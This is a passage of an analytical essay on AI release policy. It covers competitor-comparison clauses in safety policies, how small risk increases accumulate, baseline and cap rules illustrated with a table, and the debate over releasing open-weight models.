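A company therefore has to establish that the rival model is as capable, that its safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing the company's own safeguards would add little risk. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can do this reliably. Anthropic was unsure whether Claude Opus 4 had passed a danger threshold when it released the model, and it knows much less about a competitor's model. The policies also don't explain how companies would make the comparison.

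Comparing a model with a rival is easier when the rival is open-weight. A company can download the rival, remove its refusals and run both models on the same tasks, without having to guess what hidden filters its developer uses. OpenAI did part of this before releasing gpt-oss, but it retrained only its own model.

These clauses make sense only for deliberate misuse. If a model gives bad health advice, a second model with the same fault harms more people because it exposes more people to that advice. A worse competitor therefore doesn't justify leaving the fault in place.

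Under Meta's test, if two models can each help someone carry out the same attack, neither reaches the threshold, because the attack does not depend on either one. Two companies using this test could therefore both release dangerous models, each justifying its release by citing the other's model.

Courts have dealt with a similar problem in asbestos cases. Suppose a worker worked at five mines, each run by a different company, and exposure at any two was enough to cause cancer. No single company could have prevented the cancer by protecting the worker, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold all five responsible. Williams and colleagues suggest that AI companies could face similar claims, especially if they recognised a danger and then weakened their protections.

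### How small increases add up

The main objection to counting competitors' models is that total risk can keep rising while every individual decision looks acceptable. Suppose ten models are released one after another, each raises the existing risk by 5%, and each developer considers 5% acceptable. Together they raise the risk by 63% (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63), an increase that would have failed the same test if a single model had caused it.

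Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" effect. They also describe a faster version, in which one company drops its safeguards, its competitors quickly follow, and the least careful company sets the standard for everyone.

The 63% figure assumes that each model gives attackers something new. If ten companies release equally capable models, the first may add 5% and the other nine very little. But ten releases can add much more than one if developers keep making small improvements, which is closer to what happened in 2026.

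Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that OpenAI relied on a "moving target" when it compared gpt-oss with existing models. They add that DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar ability within weeks, without presenting comparable safety tests.

One remedy is for developers to compare each new model with what was available in a fixed year, such as 2023, so that earlier increases in risk stay in the calculation. Another is to cap total risk. The table applies both rules to the same ten releases.

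| Rule | Releases allowed | Total increase in risk |
|---|---|---|
| Each release may add up to 5% to the risk just before it | 10 | 63% |
| Risk may rise no more than 20% above its level on a fixed date | 3 | 16% |
| The yearly chance of a catastrophe may not exceed 3%, starting from 2% | 8 | 48% |

A fixed baseline works badly once somebody has released a dangerous open-weight model. If that model alone raises the risk by 25%, every later model fails the 20% test, including models that add no further risk. A regulator would then block closed models without preventing any harm.

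A cap has the same difficulty, and it also requires an estimate of total risk. Williams and colleagues note that total risk is harder to measure than the difference between two models, because catastrophes are rare and depend on circumstances. Someone would also have to decide who may use the remaining allowance. Otherwise, the first eight developers in the example release their models, and the ninth cannot because the others have used up the allowance.

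Regulators could instead require a company that wants to relax its safeguards to prove that a competitor's model already causes the risk, by testing whether attackers could do the same harm with it. OpenAI's policy partly does this by requiring the company to "rigorously confirm" that a competitor has released such a model. Putting the burden of proof on companies would stop them from using exaggerated claims about rivals to justify relaxing safeguards, but it would not stop a gradual rise in risk if all the claims were true.

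OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer is also weak when that developer publishes its weights. An attacker can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, so OpenAI could keep its promise with almost any working filter.

The objection is a good reason not to let companies treat a small marginal risk as permission to release anything, but it does not show that a restriction prevents more harm than the comparison with substitutes implies. A regulator needs that comparison to decide whether to restrict a particular model, and an estimate of total risk to decide how much to spend on defences and whether to limit the next open release.

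### When developers should release open weights

AI Frontiers argues that governments should allow powerful open-weight models by default and restrict one only when good evidence shows an unacceptable risk that they can't reduce in a less burdensome way, such as better screening by the companies that make DNA. Users can inspect open-weight models, adapt them to local needs and run them without sending private data to a developer. If governments allow only closed models at the frontier, everyone else will depend on a few large companies.

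The August 2025 essay relies partly on the claim that even the best models gave bad actors only "negligible advantages". That is no longer true for hacking, as GLM-5.3's Firefox exploits show, though it may still be true for beginners in biology.

Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered system in which more capable models face stricter conditions before release. Developers would have to show that they can control the risks before publishing weights, and might give the weights of some models only to verified users for approved purposes. The authors propose this mainly because nobody can recall a release that turns out to be a mistake. The tier for verified users would be fragile for the same reason, since a single leaked copy would make the weights available to everyone.

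The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. AI Frontiers would accept compulsory outside testing before release if necessary, and Özcan and colleagues want open models to remain available. They disagree about inconclusive tests, after which AI Frontiers would let the developer publish the model and Özcan and colleagues would have it wait.

The harm prevented by withholding a model depends on how soon another developer would publish a similar one. Suppose an open-weight model would raise attackers' success rate from 4% to 6%, and they make 1,000 attempts a month. Withholding it prevents 120 successful attacks if nobody else would publish a similar model for six months, but only 20 if another company would publish one after a month. However, when every developer expects a competitor to publish soon, each has a reason to publish, which makes the expectation come true.

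An early open release also weakens restrictions on closed models. Once the open-weight model in this example is released, suspending a closed model that reaches 6% prevents almost no attacks, and other companies can cite the release to justify relaxing their own safeguards. A developer that counts only direct misuse of its model will miss these effects.

Tiers would apply only to developers that a government can regulate. A US rule on cyber capabilities would not stop Z.ai or Moonshot, whose models were the strongest open-weight models in 2026, so holding back a weaker American model would prevent little harm. The case for a US rule is stronger in biology, where an American model, Beam, scored highest among open-weight models on the pathogen test.
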